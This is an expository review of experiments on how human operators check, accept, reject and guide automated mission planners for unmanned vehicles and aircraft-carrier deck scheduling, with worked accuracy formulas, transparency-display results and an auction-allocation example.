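Paul and colleagues report no statistical tests of these impressive-looking differences and don't give the number of participants. The figures would fit a very small group. For example, the percentages of missed strikes correspond exactly to 8, 3 and 2 misses out of 24, and four people would have 24 targets per condition if each flew it twice with three targets per flight. The researchers also list the flights in a fixed sequence, with the unassisted condition first and the AI condition last, repeated once. If everyone followed that order, practice on an almost identical mission would have favored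 the AI.

The results agree with those of Ruff, Narayanan and Draper in that people did well when the software asked before acting. They are not a good test of the MAUVE findings, because STAR-SKY's software relieved people of flying, which MAUVE had automated for everyone, and MAUVE's problems arose in scheduling. A pilot who accepts an offer to hold altitude and heading can take back control if it goes badly, but an operator who accepts a later attack time may have to rearrange several other attacks to make it work.

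## How often operators reject a wrong recommended plan

Participants in Carretta and colleagues' study could safely approve every attack plan. Other researchers deliberately include bad plans to test whether operators notice them. In the usual design, an automated planner recommends one plan for unmanned vehicles and lists one alternative. Exactly one of the two is right, and a fixed share of the recommendations are wrong. The researchers measure separately how often people accept right recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones.

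They need both scores because a person who approves every plan without reading it will still score 80% if the planner is right on 80% of missions.

### What an operator's review adds

Suppose the planner is right with probability *p*, and the operator accepts right plans at rate *a* and rejects wrong ones at rate *r*. Rejecting a plan means choosing the other one, so the operator ends up with the right plan in two ways, and the final accuracy is

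*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

In 100 missions with *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, the planner is right on 80. The operator accepts 72 of those plans and replaces the other 8 with wrong ones. Of the planner's 20 wrong plans, the operator corrects 10 and accepts 10. The final plan is therefore right on 82 missions, two more than with the planner alone.

Review lowers accuracy when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* is less than *p*. Subtracting *pa* from both sides gives

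(1 − *p*)*r* < *p*(1 − *a*)

The left side is the share of missions on which the operator corrects the planner, and the right side is the share on which the operator overrules it by mistake. So review does harm when more than half of the operator's rejections are mistaken, which happens in the example if *r* falls below 0.4.

A more reliable planner is harder for an operator to improve on. If *p* rises to 0.9 and the operator still rejects one right plan in ten, the operator has to catch 90% of the wrong plans to match the planner alone. At *p* = 0.95, an operator with the same rejection rate can't match the planner, because even one who caught every error would be right only 90.5% of the time.

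Operators can catch more wrong plans by being more suspicious, but they will also reject more right ones. Researchers use two measures from signal detection theory to separate suspicion from skill. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person tells right plans from wrong ones. It equals *z(a)* − *z*(1 − *r*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Bias, written *c*, equals −½[*z(a)* + *z*(1 − *r*)], and a negative value means the person leans toward agreeing. The operator in the example has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a bias of −0.64.

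A tendency to agree with the recommended plan can slightly improve overall accuracy. An operator with the same sensitivity but a stronger tendency to agree might accept 96% of right plans and reject only 32% of wrong ones. That operator would catch fewer errors but judge about 83% of all plans correctly, slightly more than the more suspicious operator.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are seldom equally serious. Approving an attack on the wrong building is worse than sending the slower of two aircraft to take a photograph. If accepting a wrong plan is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, review helps when *k*(1 − *p*)*r* exceeds *p*(1 − *a*). With *k* = 5, the operator who could not help a 95% reliable planner under equal weights does help once *r* passes 0.38.

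The formula also assumes that the right plan is available as the alternative. Outside the laboratory, an operator who rejects a plan may have to make a new one in a hurry. The operator in the first example rejects 18 plans, and if only a third of the replacements are good, the final score is 78, lower than the planner's score alone. The experiments therefore measure how well people judge plans when rejecting them is unusually easy.

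### Plans that overlooked the commander's intent

Most of these researchers varied the planner's transparency to try to improve operators' decisions to accept or reject its plans. Many of them used the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. At its first level, the display shows the planner's goals, status and proposed action. The second level adds the reasons for the proposal, such as constraints and trade-offs. The third adds the predicted outcome, including its uncertainty and the chance of failure.

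In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants act as the operator of a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The planner's first choice was wrong on three of every eight missions because, as in the Tomahawk paper-matrix test, it lacked a fact that the person had. The missing facts concerned the commander's intent or recent intelligence.

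Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes what participants saw. Before each mission, they received four messages, two of them relevant. The basic display then showed only the plan, such as a search of one sector by a particular boat. The second display added the reasons for the plan, such as vehicle speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges varied in size and color. The third also marked uncertain information by making the affected wedge or vehicle icon transparent and adding a line of text, such as a warning that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

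Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the second and third displays, and the size of the improvement over the first display. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying the accuracy formula to those rates.

| Display | Accepted right plans | Rejected wrong plans | Final accuracy (planner alone: 62.5%) | Planner reliability above which review would do harm |
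|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 70% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 88% |

Showing the reasons for a plan made participants more likely to accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Adding notices about uncertainty raised the rejection of wrong plans by another 14 points but barely changed the acceptance of right ones, so the notices did not just make people warier in general. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not report a higher workload.

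These are the most encouraging results for transparency in plan review, but the planner was wrong unusually often, in three of every eight plans, which gave participants good reason to keep looking for errors. The last column of the table shows that, even with the best display, the same acceptance and rejection rates would make the results of a 90% reliable planner worse. People would probably reject fewer plans from a planner they knew to be better, so the column illustrates the risk of applying these rates elsewhere and is not a forecast. Each participant also saw only three wrong plans per display, which is a small sample for judging anyone's vigilance.

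### When more information stopped helping

Stowers and colleagues tested a related interface in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016). Even their simplest display showed reasons for both plans and how heavily the planner weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The next display added each plan's projected success on those four factors. The fullest one also listed information the planner lacked and the assumptions used in its place, for instance that a search would find the missing man quickly.

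Participants accepted correct plans most often with the fullest display and least often with the simplest, but they rated the interface least usable when it included uncertainty. Bhaskara points out that Stowers and colleagues did not report the statistics behind these differences. A later experiment by the same group, published in 2020, also found that people used the planner's advice more accurately with greater transparency, and that their decisions were no slower and their workload no higher.

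Wright and colleagues found a case in which one more line of text undid the benefit. Their participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering messages and watching for threats. The software sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report it came from.

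According to Bhaskara's account, participants who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason, but participants who saw both the reason and the report's age did not. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted or spread since, and the display didn't show which. The three groups did not differ in how often they rejected correct recommendations or in how long they took. Both this experiment and Mercado and colleagues' gave people information about the weakness of the planner's evidence, but readers have to infer that weakness from a time stamp, whereas they can read it directly in "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

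### Errors in the planner's own calculations

In the experiments by Mercado and colleagues, the planner correctly processed incomplete information. A group at the University of Western Australia has focused on planners that make mistakes with information already on the screen. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used the group's standard task, in which students choose one of two vehicles to search an area.

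Each vehicle has a score for travel time, for how easily others could discover it, and for fuel use. Lower scores are better. The three scores have different weights in every mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, each with a number to add to or subtract from a score. A condition affects a vehicle's scores only if it lies on that vehicle's path.

Suppose travel time has a weight of 80%, vehicle 1 scores 40 for time and vehicle 2 scores 45. Rain on vehicle 1's path adds 10, which makes vehicle 2 the right choice. If the planner doesn't account for the rain, it compares 40 with 45 and recommends vehicle 1.

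With the low-transparency display, students saw the recommendation and how heavily the planner weighted each score. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the planner rated better on each score, with a bar chart of its calculations. In the example, vehicle 1's time bar would show 40 with no rain symbol above it. Students could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. The researchers also planted some errors that left the recommendation right, so students couldn't simply reject a plan whenever they saw a mistake.

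With high transparency, the students could therefore see the evidence of every error. The next table shows its effect in these two experiments and in an earlier one with the same kind of task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024).

| Experiment | Students | Planner right | Accepting right plans | Rejecting wrong plans | Time for correct decisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
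| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 | 75% | More often | No significant difference | Shorter | Lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 73 | 80% | More often (92%, against 88%) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 80% | More often | No significant difference | Shorter | No significant difference |

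Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six of the group's experiments. High transparency helped students accept right plans and decide faster, and it lowered the workload they felt. It did not make them significantly better at rejecting wrong plans, and it increased their tendency to agree with recommendations.

Students using the fuller display could therefore make better decisions overall without being any better at catching errors. In the first 2025 experiment, 80% of the plans were right, so the four-point rise in acceptance of correct plans added about three points to final accuracy. The rejection rate for wrong plans would have had to fall by 16 points to cancel that gain. That rate was somewhat lower with high transparency, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = .09 across all three displays in the experiment).

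The stronger bias toward agreement may not have been a mistake either. The bias that maximizes correct choices is −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]/*d′*, where *p* is the planner's reliability and *d′* is the operator's sensitivity. With an 80% reliable planner and a sensitivity of 2, which would roughly fit the students' acceptance rate, the best bias is −0.69. The students averaged −0.30 with low transparency and −0.48 with high transparency, so higher transparency seems to have moved them closer to the best value. If the purpose of review is to catch rare but serious errors, though, the change was in the wrong direction.

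Students probably missed errors partly because the chart made a wrong plan look as orderly as a right one. A student who didn't notice that the rain symbol was missing saw three neat bars and a green border around the planner's preferred vehicle. Confirming a plan from the chart is quick, but checking the chart against the map takes nearly as much work as solving the problem unaided. The shorter decision times fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers timed only correct decisions, most of which were acceptances.

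*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that in a similar task, studied by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong plans and less able to tell right plans from wrong ones. It is unclear why the same general approach helped slightly in most experiments but did harm in one.

The contrast with Mercado and colleagues' results may come from the kind of error. A person who has just read that the commander wants a certain vehicle held back has information the planner lacks, and can see that the order is missing from the planner's listed reasons. The Western Australian students had no such information and had to check the calculations. But the two sets of experiments also differed in how often the planner was wrong and in whether the display indicated uncertainty, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as an experiment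 that uses one display and includes both kinds of error.

### Reliability, confidence and time pressure

Students may also examine a planner less closely when it is usually right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues varied both the planner's reliability and its transparency. They compared medium and high transparency, leaving out low transparency because it had produced poor results in earlier studies. With the less reliable planner, high transparency helped people reject wrong plans and made them less likely to reject correct ones. With the more reliable planner, people missed a larger share of the wrong plans, and high transparency did not prevent this.

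Operators are least likely to notice a planner's mistakes when the planner is most reliable. Under the accuracy formula, this is less alarming than it sounds, because a reliable planner makes fewer errors and operators gain less by looking for them. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on the operator as a safeguard.

A planner might help by indicating which of its plans deserve a closer look. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the 131 students saw with each recommendation whether the planner was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers told them meant 90% and 60%. The two ratings appeared about equally often, so roughly four-fifths of the wrong plans came with the lower one, which should have made it a useful clue.

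The best responses to the two notes are quite different. Extra suspicion helps only if *r* rises by more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the fall in *a*. At 60% reliability, catching 10 percentage points more of the wrong plans is worthwhile if acceptance of right plans drops by less than about 7 points. At 90%, the drop must be less than about 1 point.

When the planner was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong plans, but they also rejected more right ones, took longer and reported more workload. Overall, the group with the confidence notes was no more accurate than the group without them, and the notes did not lead students to make better use of the high-transparency display. Students seem to have responded to lower confidence by disagreeing more often rather than by looking for what was wrong.

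In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), pilots benefited from similar information about an aid for dealing with ice in flight. Those who saw how confident the aid was followed its wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But its low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, so a pilot with two choices could do well by always rejecting it. Some pilots reported doing that. This shortcut doesn't work when the less confident advice is still right 60% of the time.

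Raising the stakes has had mixed effects. In 2021, Loft and colleagues told participants that they would lose more of a cash bonus for mistakes on high-risk missions. Participants checked the advice more on those missions and rejected more of the wrong plans. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method in their first experiment and found no effect on accuracy. Losing part of a bonus worth at most 30 Australian dollars is much less serious than military risk, so neither result is strong evidence of how operators would behave with lives at stake.

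Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning that connects them. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in later work, greater transparency did not offset the harm to accuracy from time pressure or from a second task. Both are common in replanning, which seriously limits how much transparency can help there. Even the ordinary missions in these experiments lasted no more than about 30 seconds, so students had little opportunity to check a plan thoroughly.

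### Explanations on request

Tatasciore and colleagues wanted to know whether people would study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. In one condition of each 2025 experiment, students either chose between the two displays at the start of a mission or could switch to the fuller one at any point. The extra information appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen, so asking for it had no drawback.

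Students asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never used it and 12 used it every time. Students in the first experiment chose it more often for missions they expected to be hard (an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others), but not significantly more often for high-risk missions.

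Having the choice did not help the students reject wrong plans or improve their sensitivity compared with either fixed display. It also raised their workload ratings in the first experiment. The researchers were reluctant to conclude that the students had asked too rarely, because the missions on which they asked were probably harder to begin with.

Explanations on request have a more basic problem. People ask for them when a mission looks hard, but the planner can also make a mistake on a mission that looks easy. If it misses the rain in the example above, the operator sees a confident recommendation with one dominant weight and has no obvious reason to investigate.

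### Choosing without a recommendation

The mere presence of a recommendation may discourage checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by comparing missions with and without one. Each of their 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without, with up to a minute per mission. In both conditions, one group saw no further information, another saw a bar chart of the software's final scores, and a third saw how the software had calculated them. As before, some of the calculations were wrong.

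After choosing a vehicle, students who had seen a chart judged whether its information was accurate. They judged this better when the software had not recommended anything. This is good evidence that a recommendation makes people scrutinize information less, because the chart was the same in both cases.

Yet students chose vehicles more accurately and faster with the recommendation, which was usually right. The chart significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. Students without a recommendation examined the software's work more closely and noticed more of its errors, but they had to combine three weighted scores themselves, which left plenty of room for new mistakes.

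Gegoff and colleagues did not test a procedure in which operators choose a plan before seeing the recommendation. Operators would then assess the plans independently, which seeing the recommendation first discourages, and they would still get the planner's answer. The two-plan model gives a rough idea of the results. Suppose the planner is right in 80% of missions, the operator alone is right in 75%, and their errors are independent. They would agree on the right plan in 60% of missions and on the wrong one in 5%. They would disagree in the other 35%, with the planner right in 20% of all missions and the operator right in 15%.

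If the operator always defers to the planner when they disagree, the final accuracy is 80%, and choosing first has achieved nothing. If the operator always keeps the first choice, accuracy is only 75%. Choosing first therefore helps only if the operator rechecks the disputed missions, which are about a third of the total. If the operator finds the right plan for 70% of these, accuracy rises to 84.5%. However, the operator must also plan every mission from scratch, which may be impossible in the time available. And if the operator and the planner get the same hard missions wrong, they will agree on more wrong plans, which will then go through.

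### From students to trained crews

The Western Australian results all come from students, many of whom were still improving at the end. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, comparisons between different students at the same stage showed that high transparency made no difference to acceptance in the first block of 50 missions but helped in the last. People evidently need practice before they can use a detailed display. Trained operators might learn to spot a missing symbol at a glance, but they might equally learn to trust a planner that has worked well for months.

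Experiments with experts in other fields offer some support for transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists studies of automated driving, soldier movement, nuclear plant control and ship navigation, most of which found that transparency improved performance. None of those jobs consists of choosing between two vehicle plans.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 rated US Army aviators worked on simultaneous cockpit-style tasks while software offered relief when it estimated that their load was too high. Displays that showed the software's state and its reasons increased the aviators' workload (p = .002) and made them worse at monitoring the system. The aviators also understood and predicted the situation better with displays that left the reasons out.

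The aviators did not accept or reject plans in this experiment, so it can't show whether they would have caught a planner's errors. It does, however, cast doubt on the finding that transparency adds no workload. Students in the vehicle task could give each recommendation their full attention, and an explanation saved them some arithmetic. But for someone already managing several tasks, an explanation is one more thing to read. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing reasons only on demand or in particular phases of a flight.

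Designers at the German Aerospace Center have adopted a similar compromise for fighter pilots who will manage several drones from the cockpit. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a display that sets the current plan beside two alternatives. It shows each plan's expected success rate, with separate bars for risk and for how well the plan meets the mission's objectives. Colored icons below the bars mark problems such as timing or danger to the drones, and the pilot can click on them for details. In the paper's example, a missile launcher appears beside an airfield, the current plan's expected success falls to an alarming level, and the planner offers two ways around the threat.

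This makes it easy to compare plans when the planner's information is correct. If the planner has overlooked a second launcher, the success rate will be too high and the danger icon will stay gray, just as the bar for vehicle 1 stayed too short when the planner missed the rain. The pilot would have to open the details unprompted, and the students who could do so without penalty did it on fewer than half of their missions. Ernst and colleagues developed the display with fighter pilots and plan to evaluate it with them next. Including a few wrong plans in that evaluation would show whether trained crews can find errors that the students missed.

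## Unmanned-vehicle plans with and without an operator's guidance

When students in the vehicle-choice experiments caught a planner's error, they could only pick the other plan. Operators of unmanned vehicles can often contribute earlier, by telling the planner where to search or which goals matter most. To find out what this guidance adds, researchers need to run the same missions with the planner alone, because a comparison of two interfaces has an operator in both conditions.

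An operator can improve on a planner that lacks a relevant fact, such as a report that another launcher is about to appear, or one that has all the relevant facts but too little computing time to find the best plan. Better search methods help only with the shortage of time, so it matters which problem the operators in an experiment were correcting.

### The OPS-USERS test bed

Cummings and colleagues used a test bed called OPS-USERS, where simulated vehicles find, track and destroy targets and divide the work by auction. One operator supervises a rotary-wing UAV, a fixed-wing UAV, an unmanned boat and an armed UAV. The operator marks search areas, classifies each new target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approves weapon releases, but can't give orders to individual vehicles.

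When the planner has a better plan, the operator can open a screen that compares it with the current one. The operator can accept the new plan, keep the old one, or drag a task that the planner left out into a triangle marked "assign". The planner then tries to fit the task in. The task pops back out if there isn't enough time or fuel, or if it conflicts with a more important one.

Vehicles with time to spare can search on their own. The planner keeps a map divided into cells, each with a probability *p* of containing an undiscovered target. After a vehicle looks at a cell, the planner changes the probability to

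*p* × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the share of the cell that the vehicle saw. If it saw half of a cell with a probability of 0.2, the new figure is 0.1. Because targets move, probability also spreads from each cell to its neighbors over time.

Each vehicle follows the path most likely to reveal new targets, but it plans only four waypoints ahead. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With five choices at each waypoint, there would be 625 paths of four waypoints and about 390,000 of eight. The short horizon keeps the calculation fast enough to repeat every second, but a vehicle may keep searching a poor area because a much better one lies just beyond the fourth waypoint. An operator can guide the vehicle toward the distant area by marking it as a search task.

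### Dividing three tasks by auction

The vehicles divide the tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the algorithm for fleets without a central planner. A bundle is the list of tasks a vehicle is bidding for, in the order it added them. The vehicle's bid for a task is the amount the task would add to its plan's score. That amount depends on the tasks already in the bundle, because visiting one place first delays arrival at the next.

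Suppose two vehicles have to divide tasks A, B and C, and the tasks would add these invented amounts to their scores.

| Task added | Already in the bundle | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 10 | 12 |
| B | Nothing | 9 | 7 |
| C | Nothing | 4 | 8 |
| B | A | 6 | 5 |
| C | A | 3 | 7 |
| C | A and B | 1 | 6 |
| B | A and C | 4 | 4 |
| C | B | 3 | 6 |

The auction then runs as follows.

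1. Each vehicle builds a bundle by repeatedly adding the task that gains it the most. Vehicle 1 bids 10 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C. Vehicle 2 bids 12 for A, 7 for C and 4 for B.
2. The vehicles exchange bids. Vehicle 2 has the higher bids for A and C, and vehicle 1 has the higher bid for B.
3. Vehicle 1 has lost A, so it releases A and everything it added afterward, including B. Its bid of 6 for B assumed that it would also be doing A, which is no longer true. Vehicle 2 has lost only B, the last task in its bundle, and keeps the others.
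4. Vehicle 1 bids again. It can't beat 12 for A. But B is now worth 9 to it, so it bids 9. Adding C would gain it only 3, which is less than vehicle 2's bid of 7.
5. The vehicles exchange bids again and find no conflict. Vehicle 1 does B, vehicle 2 does A and C, and the total score is 9 + 12 + 7, or 28.

The release rule in the third step is still in use. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes it in a version of the algorithm for vehicles that exchange messages at different times.

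No other division scores higher in this example, but the auction does not always find the best one. Suppose vehicle 1 would gain 10 from task X or 9 from task Y, but only 1 from Y if it already had X. Vehicle 2 would gain 9 from X and nothing from Y. Vehicle 1 wins X with its bid of 10 and then takes Y, for a total of 11. Sending vehicle 1 to Y and vehicle 2 to X would have scored 18. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) state in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that the algorithm guarantees at least 50% of the best possible score.

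An operator who noticed this poor division in OPS-USERS couldn't swap the two vehicles directly, but could change which tasks were up for auction. The guarantee also applies only to the planner's own formula, so a plan could get a perfect score and still send the vehicles to search the wrong places.

### More targets found, but no more destroyed

The mission needed a person to identify targets and approve weapons, so Cummings and colleagues had one person act as a perfectly obedient operator for their comparison. This person accepted every plan the software proposed, usually in less than half a second, and never added a search task unprompted. The operator completed 27 trials, nine at each of three intervals between prompts to review a new plan: 30, 45 and 120 seconds.

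Another 31 people trained for about half an hour, then each completed three ten-minute sessions, one at each interval. The researchers compared the obedient operator with only the nine who followed the instruction to review plans when prompted. These nine changed about 30% of the plans and accepted the rest.

| Measure | Nine guiding operators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at the two shorter intervals, but no significant difference at 120 seconds (p = .411) |
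| Targets found | More at every interval, by at least 20% and up to 50% |
| Time that found targets stayed under observation | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = .974) |

The gain of up to 50% is in the number of targets found, such as nine instead of six. Operators increased the number of targets found by more than they increased the area searched, which suggests that they sent vehicles to better places as well as to more of them. Cummings and colleagues think people were good at judging when to return to an area a vehicle had already searched. This is plausible with moving targets, but they didn't test it separately.

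The nine operators had also performed significantly better than the other 22 participants, so the 50% reflects what cooperative and fairly skilled people can add and would probably be smaller for all 31. Most participants ignored the prompts or only partly followed them, a problem that later experiments on operator agreement addressed.

The comparison also combines two kinds of guidance. The nine operators could add search tasks and change the proposed schedules, while the obedient operator did neither. Since the planner's choices of where to search were shortsighted, the added search tasks may have produced most of the gain. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a group that could add search tasks but had to accept every schedule.

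Some of the advantage of guidance in area covered came from how often the vehicles replanned. With the obedient operator, they covered more ground as the replanning interval lengthened, probably because they had more time to search between plans. At 120 seconds, they covered about as much as they did with guidance. A longer interval could therefore have closed part of the gap in area without guidance, but the gap in targets found remained above 20%.

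Tracking depends on fast and precise calculation. The planner has to combine each target's last known speed and position with the locations and sensors of all the vehicles, then schedule a return visit before the target is lost. A person can't keep repeating that calculation for several targets. Operators also had little room to improve tracking, because the planner already kept targets under observation 79% to 99% of the time. They could help only by sending a vehicle to look for a target that had already disappeared.

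Operators had even less to contribute to destroying a hostile target. Once they had classified it, the armed UAV followed it automatically and waited for permission to fire, which a person gave in both conditions. Even so, it is odd that the extra targets found had no measured effect on this last stage of the mission, since operators who find more targets should usually have more hostile ones to attack. Perhaps the extra targets were mostly friendly, or were found too late in a ten-minute session. Cummings and colleagues do not explain the result.

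### Changing the planner's priorities

In that experiment, the formula for scoring plans stayed the same throughout. It rewarded plans that included many tasks, especially important ones, and that got vehicles to them quickly. Clare and colleagues modified OPS-USERS so that operators could change the formula during a mission by choosing among five priorities:

- covering as much area as possible
- carrying out the operator's search tasks, or circling where the operator asked
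- tracking known targets
- destroying hostile targets
- saving fuel

A selected priority received a weight of 1 and an unselected one a weight of 0.05. Destroying hostile targets instead had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner wouldn't schedule an attack without being asked.

Suppose that one plan covers 80% of the area and tracks 20% of the known targets, while another covers 40% and tracks 90%. If the planner adds the two figures, with a weight of 1 for a goal the operator has selected and 0.05 for one the operator hasn't, then selecting only area gives the first plan 0.81 and the second 0.445. Selecting only tracking reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.24 and 0.92. With both selected, the second plan scores higher, by 1.3 to 1.0.

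Thirty people took part, ten with each of three interfaces. One group could not change the original formula, another could select one priority at a time, and the third could select any combination of priorities. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, from searching widely to searching the southern part of the map, then to close tracking, and finally to destroying hostile targets.

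The groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With only ten in each group, a difference would have to be very large, about 1.3 standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

The group that could combine priorities had better situation awareness. They answered chat questions about the mission more accurately than the single-priority group (p = .013), and their advantage over the fixed-formula group was close to significant (p = .057). They also reclassified unknown targets better than the fixed-formula group after intelligence arrived (p = .003). In the mission with changing orders, they answered the timed chat questions faster than the fixed-formula group, which Clare and colleagues took as a sign of spare attention. The share of time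 that operators were busy did not differ among the groups.

People who could combine priorities also changed the formula less often than those who had to choose one, an average of 12.4 times per mission compared with 28.3. Someone who wants to track targets and save fuel can select both at once instead of switching between them. The fixed-formula group had nothing to change, so the experiment doesn't show that adjustable priorities reduced intervention overall.

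Focusing on one priority helped when the orders had a single clear goal. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, the single-priority group found more targets than either of the other groups. But three of its ten members destroyed a hostile target while the orders still forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. The difference would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = .03, Fisher's exact test), but three people are not many, and the cause could have been inexperience or poor training.

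### Changing the criteria or editing the plan

All three groups could also add search tasks and change the proposed schedules. The experiment therefore tested the benefit of adjustable priorities to operators who could already edit plans, which may be why mission performance changed so little. An operator limited to the fixed formula could still get vehicles to search a neglected area by creating a task there.

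Changing the criteria and editing a plan correct different kinds of fault. If the planner keeps sending vehicles to watch known targets when the orders are to search a wide area, an operator can fix the current plan by forcing a search task into the schedule, but the next plan may have the same fault because the formula hasn't changed. Selecting area coverage as a priority corrects later plans too, though it may also disturb parts of the current plan that were fine. If the operator knows something about one place, such as a harbor where a boat is likely to appear at noon, they have to edit the plan or add a task, because no combination of the five priorities will keep a vehicle there until noon.

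Even people with the most flexible criteria ran into this limit. One complained about the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues had 20 pairs of participants search for targets with six simulated UAVs. Participants either assigned all the tasks themselves or started from a planner's assignments. If a participant moved one UAV to a different task, the planner kept that choice and reassigned the other tasks among the remaining UAVs. Participants sometimes disliked the new assignments and had to edit those too.

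Participants made about five manual assignments per run with the planner, compared with about 25 without it. They also clicked less but did not find significantly more targets (p = .642). When no UAVs dropped out during the mission, they rated the workload higher with the planner than without it (35.2 compared with 28.9). When UAVs did drop out, they rated it slightly lower with the planner (29.9 compared with 31.0). Operators probably welcome a planner more when they have a plan to repair. Ramchurn and colleagues did not test the planner's assignments without human edits, so it is unknown whether the five or so manual changes improved them.

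Measuring improvement is harder when people have goals that the score leaves out. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned UAV missions in advance. Participants made the best plans, judged by mission time and target value, with the interface that did not let them change the formula. When they could change it, they also considered risk and distance, although their instructions emphasized time and value. Those plans may have been worse, or they may have been sensible for someone who cares about losing aircraft.

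### Expert rules on an aircraft carrier

Planners on an aircraft carrier face a similar scheduling problem. They decide which aircraft uses which launch catapult and in what order returning aircraft land, and they have to replan quickly when something breaks. For *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) interviewed more than two dozen naval personnel and reduced their methods to nine rules. These include changing the schedule as little as possible, spreading work evenly across the deck, and halting operations if anyone is in immediate danger.

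The researchers compared these rules with an optimizer that minimized the total time to complete all the aircraft's tasks, giving more weight to important aircraft. It kept to limits on fuel and on which catapults could launch together. To work in real time, it stopped searching after about half a second. In these tests, its plans were within about 2% of the best possible score by its own formula.

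One operator did the replanning in both conditions, either applying the rules by hand or using the optimizer. The optimizer was never run alone. Each method was tested on three scenarios 30 times, with random variation in how long tasks took.

| Scenario | Plan by the expert rules | Plan with the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| A catapult fails while 20 aircraft are launching | Less work for aircraft and crew | No significant difference in mission time |
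| Two returning aircraft develop faults | 55.5 minutes; aircraft with the fuel leak moves up 11 places | 54.4 minutes; the same aircraft moves up one place |
| Two urgent launches coincide with landings and a fuel leak | 45.9 minutes; few changes to the landing order | 47.2 minutes; changes to almost every aircraft's place |

The rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the optimizer on 3, with no statistically significant difference on the other 3. These counts overstate the rules' advantage, partly because several of the measures overlap. Delaying an aircraft, for example, can increase its own working time, the crew's working time and the length of the mission. Also, with 30 runs per method, even a small difference could be statistically significant, and the methods never differed by much more than a minute in total time.

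The last scenario shows why a nearly perfect score did not produce the better plan. Every change in the landing order took a little time, but the optimizer's formula did not account for it. The optimizer rearranged almost the whole queue to save time and lost more time than it saved. The experts' rule of changing as little as possible avoided this problem, even though nobody had calculated how much time the changes took.

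In the scenario with two faulty aircraft, the optimizer finished sooner by accepting a smaller safety margin. It left the leaking aircraft near its original place because the aircraft could still land before reaching its fuel limit. The rules brought that aircraft in much earlier in case something else went wrong. Ryan and colleagues found no serious loss of safety from the optimizer's plan and suggested that the experts might be more cautious than necessary. But simulations with few accidents will usually make a rule meant for rare accidents look wasteful.

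*Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reported preliminary results in which the optimizer did worse than the rules in the launch scenario but better in the more constrained landing scenario. The researchers thought planning software might gain an advantage as operations became more complex. In the 2013 results, however, the optimizer did worst in the most complex scenario.

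The 2011 paper also gives an example of brittleness. If a crew member stepped too close to a catapult, the system shut the catapult down until the person moved away. The optimizer treated the shutdown as permanent and made a new plan without that catapult, whereas the experts' rules assumed that the person would move.

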